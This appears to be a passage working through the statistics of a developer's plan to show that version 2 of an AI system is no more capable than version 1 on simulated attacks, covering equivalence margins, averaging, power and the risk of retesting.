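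Version 2 doesn't pass the equivalence test on the simulated attacks. A ratio of 1.25 allows the success rate to rise from 8.0% to 10.0%, and the data are compatible with a rise to 11.7%. This treats version 1's 8.0% as exact, but a test of the ratio itself gives an upper bound of about 1.55, which is also above 1.25. The attacks also don't show that version 2 exceeds the margin, because the lower end of the 90% interval for the gain is below zero. If every size of gain was equally likely beforehand, there is about a 35% chance that the true gain is above 2 percentage points.

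The claim covered both tests, so the developer has not established it. Averaging the two gains would have given 1.3 points with an upper bound of 2.6, which would appear to pass with a margin of 3. The plan rightly rules out averaging, because the simulated attacks are closer to the harm than the questions are.

The developer could have calculated before testing that the plan included too few simulated attacks. Even if the two versions were equally capable, 400 attacks gave only about a 45% chance of passing the attack test, and the chance of passing both tests was about 43%. The developer needed about 1,080 attacks for 80% power on the attack test alone.

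According to the plan, the developer now treats version 2 as more capable and runs a larger test. This gives version 2 a second chance to pass by luck. If the true gain equals the margin, version 2 has an almost 10% chance of passing at least one of two separate tests at the 5% level. Running the new test at the 1% level, on tasks that neither version has attempted, keeps that chance below 6%. The new test needs about 1,760 tasks if version 2 is no better than version 1, but about 28,000 if its true gain is the 1.5 points already observed. If the developer can't build close to that many simulated attacks, it would do better to assess version 2's risk directly.
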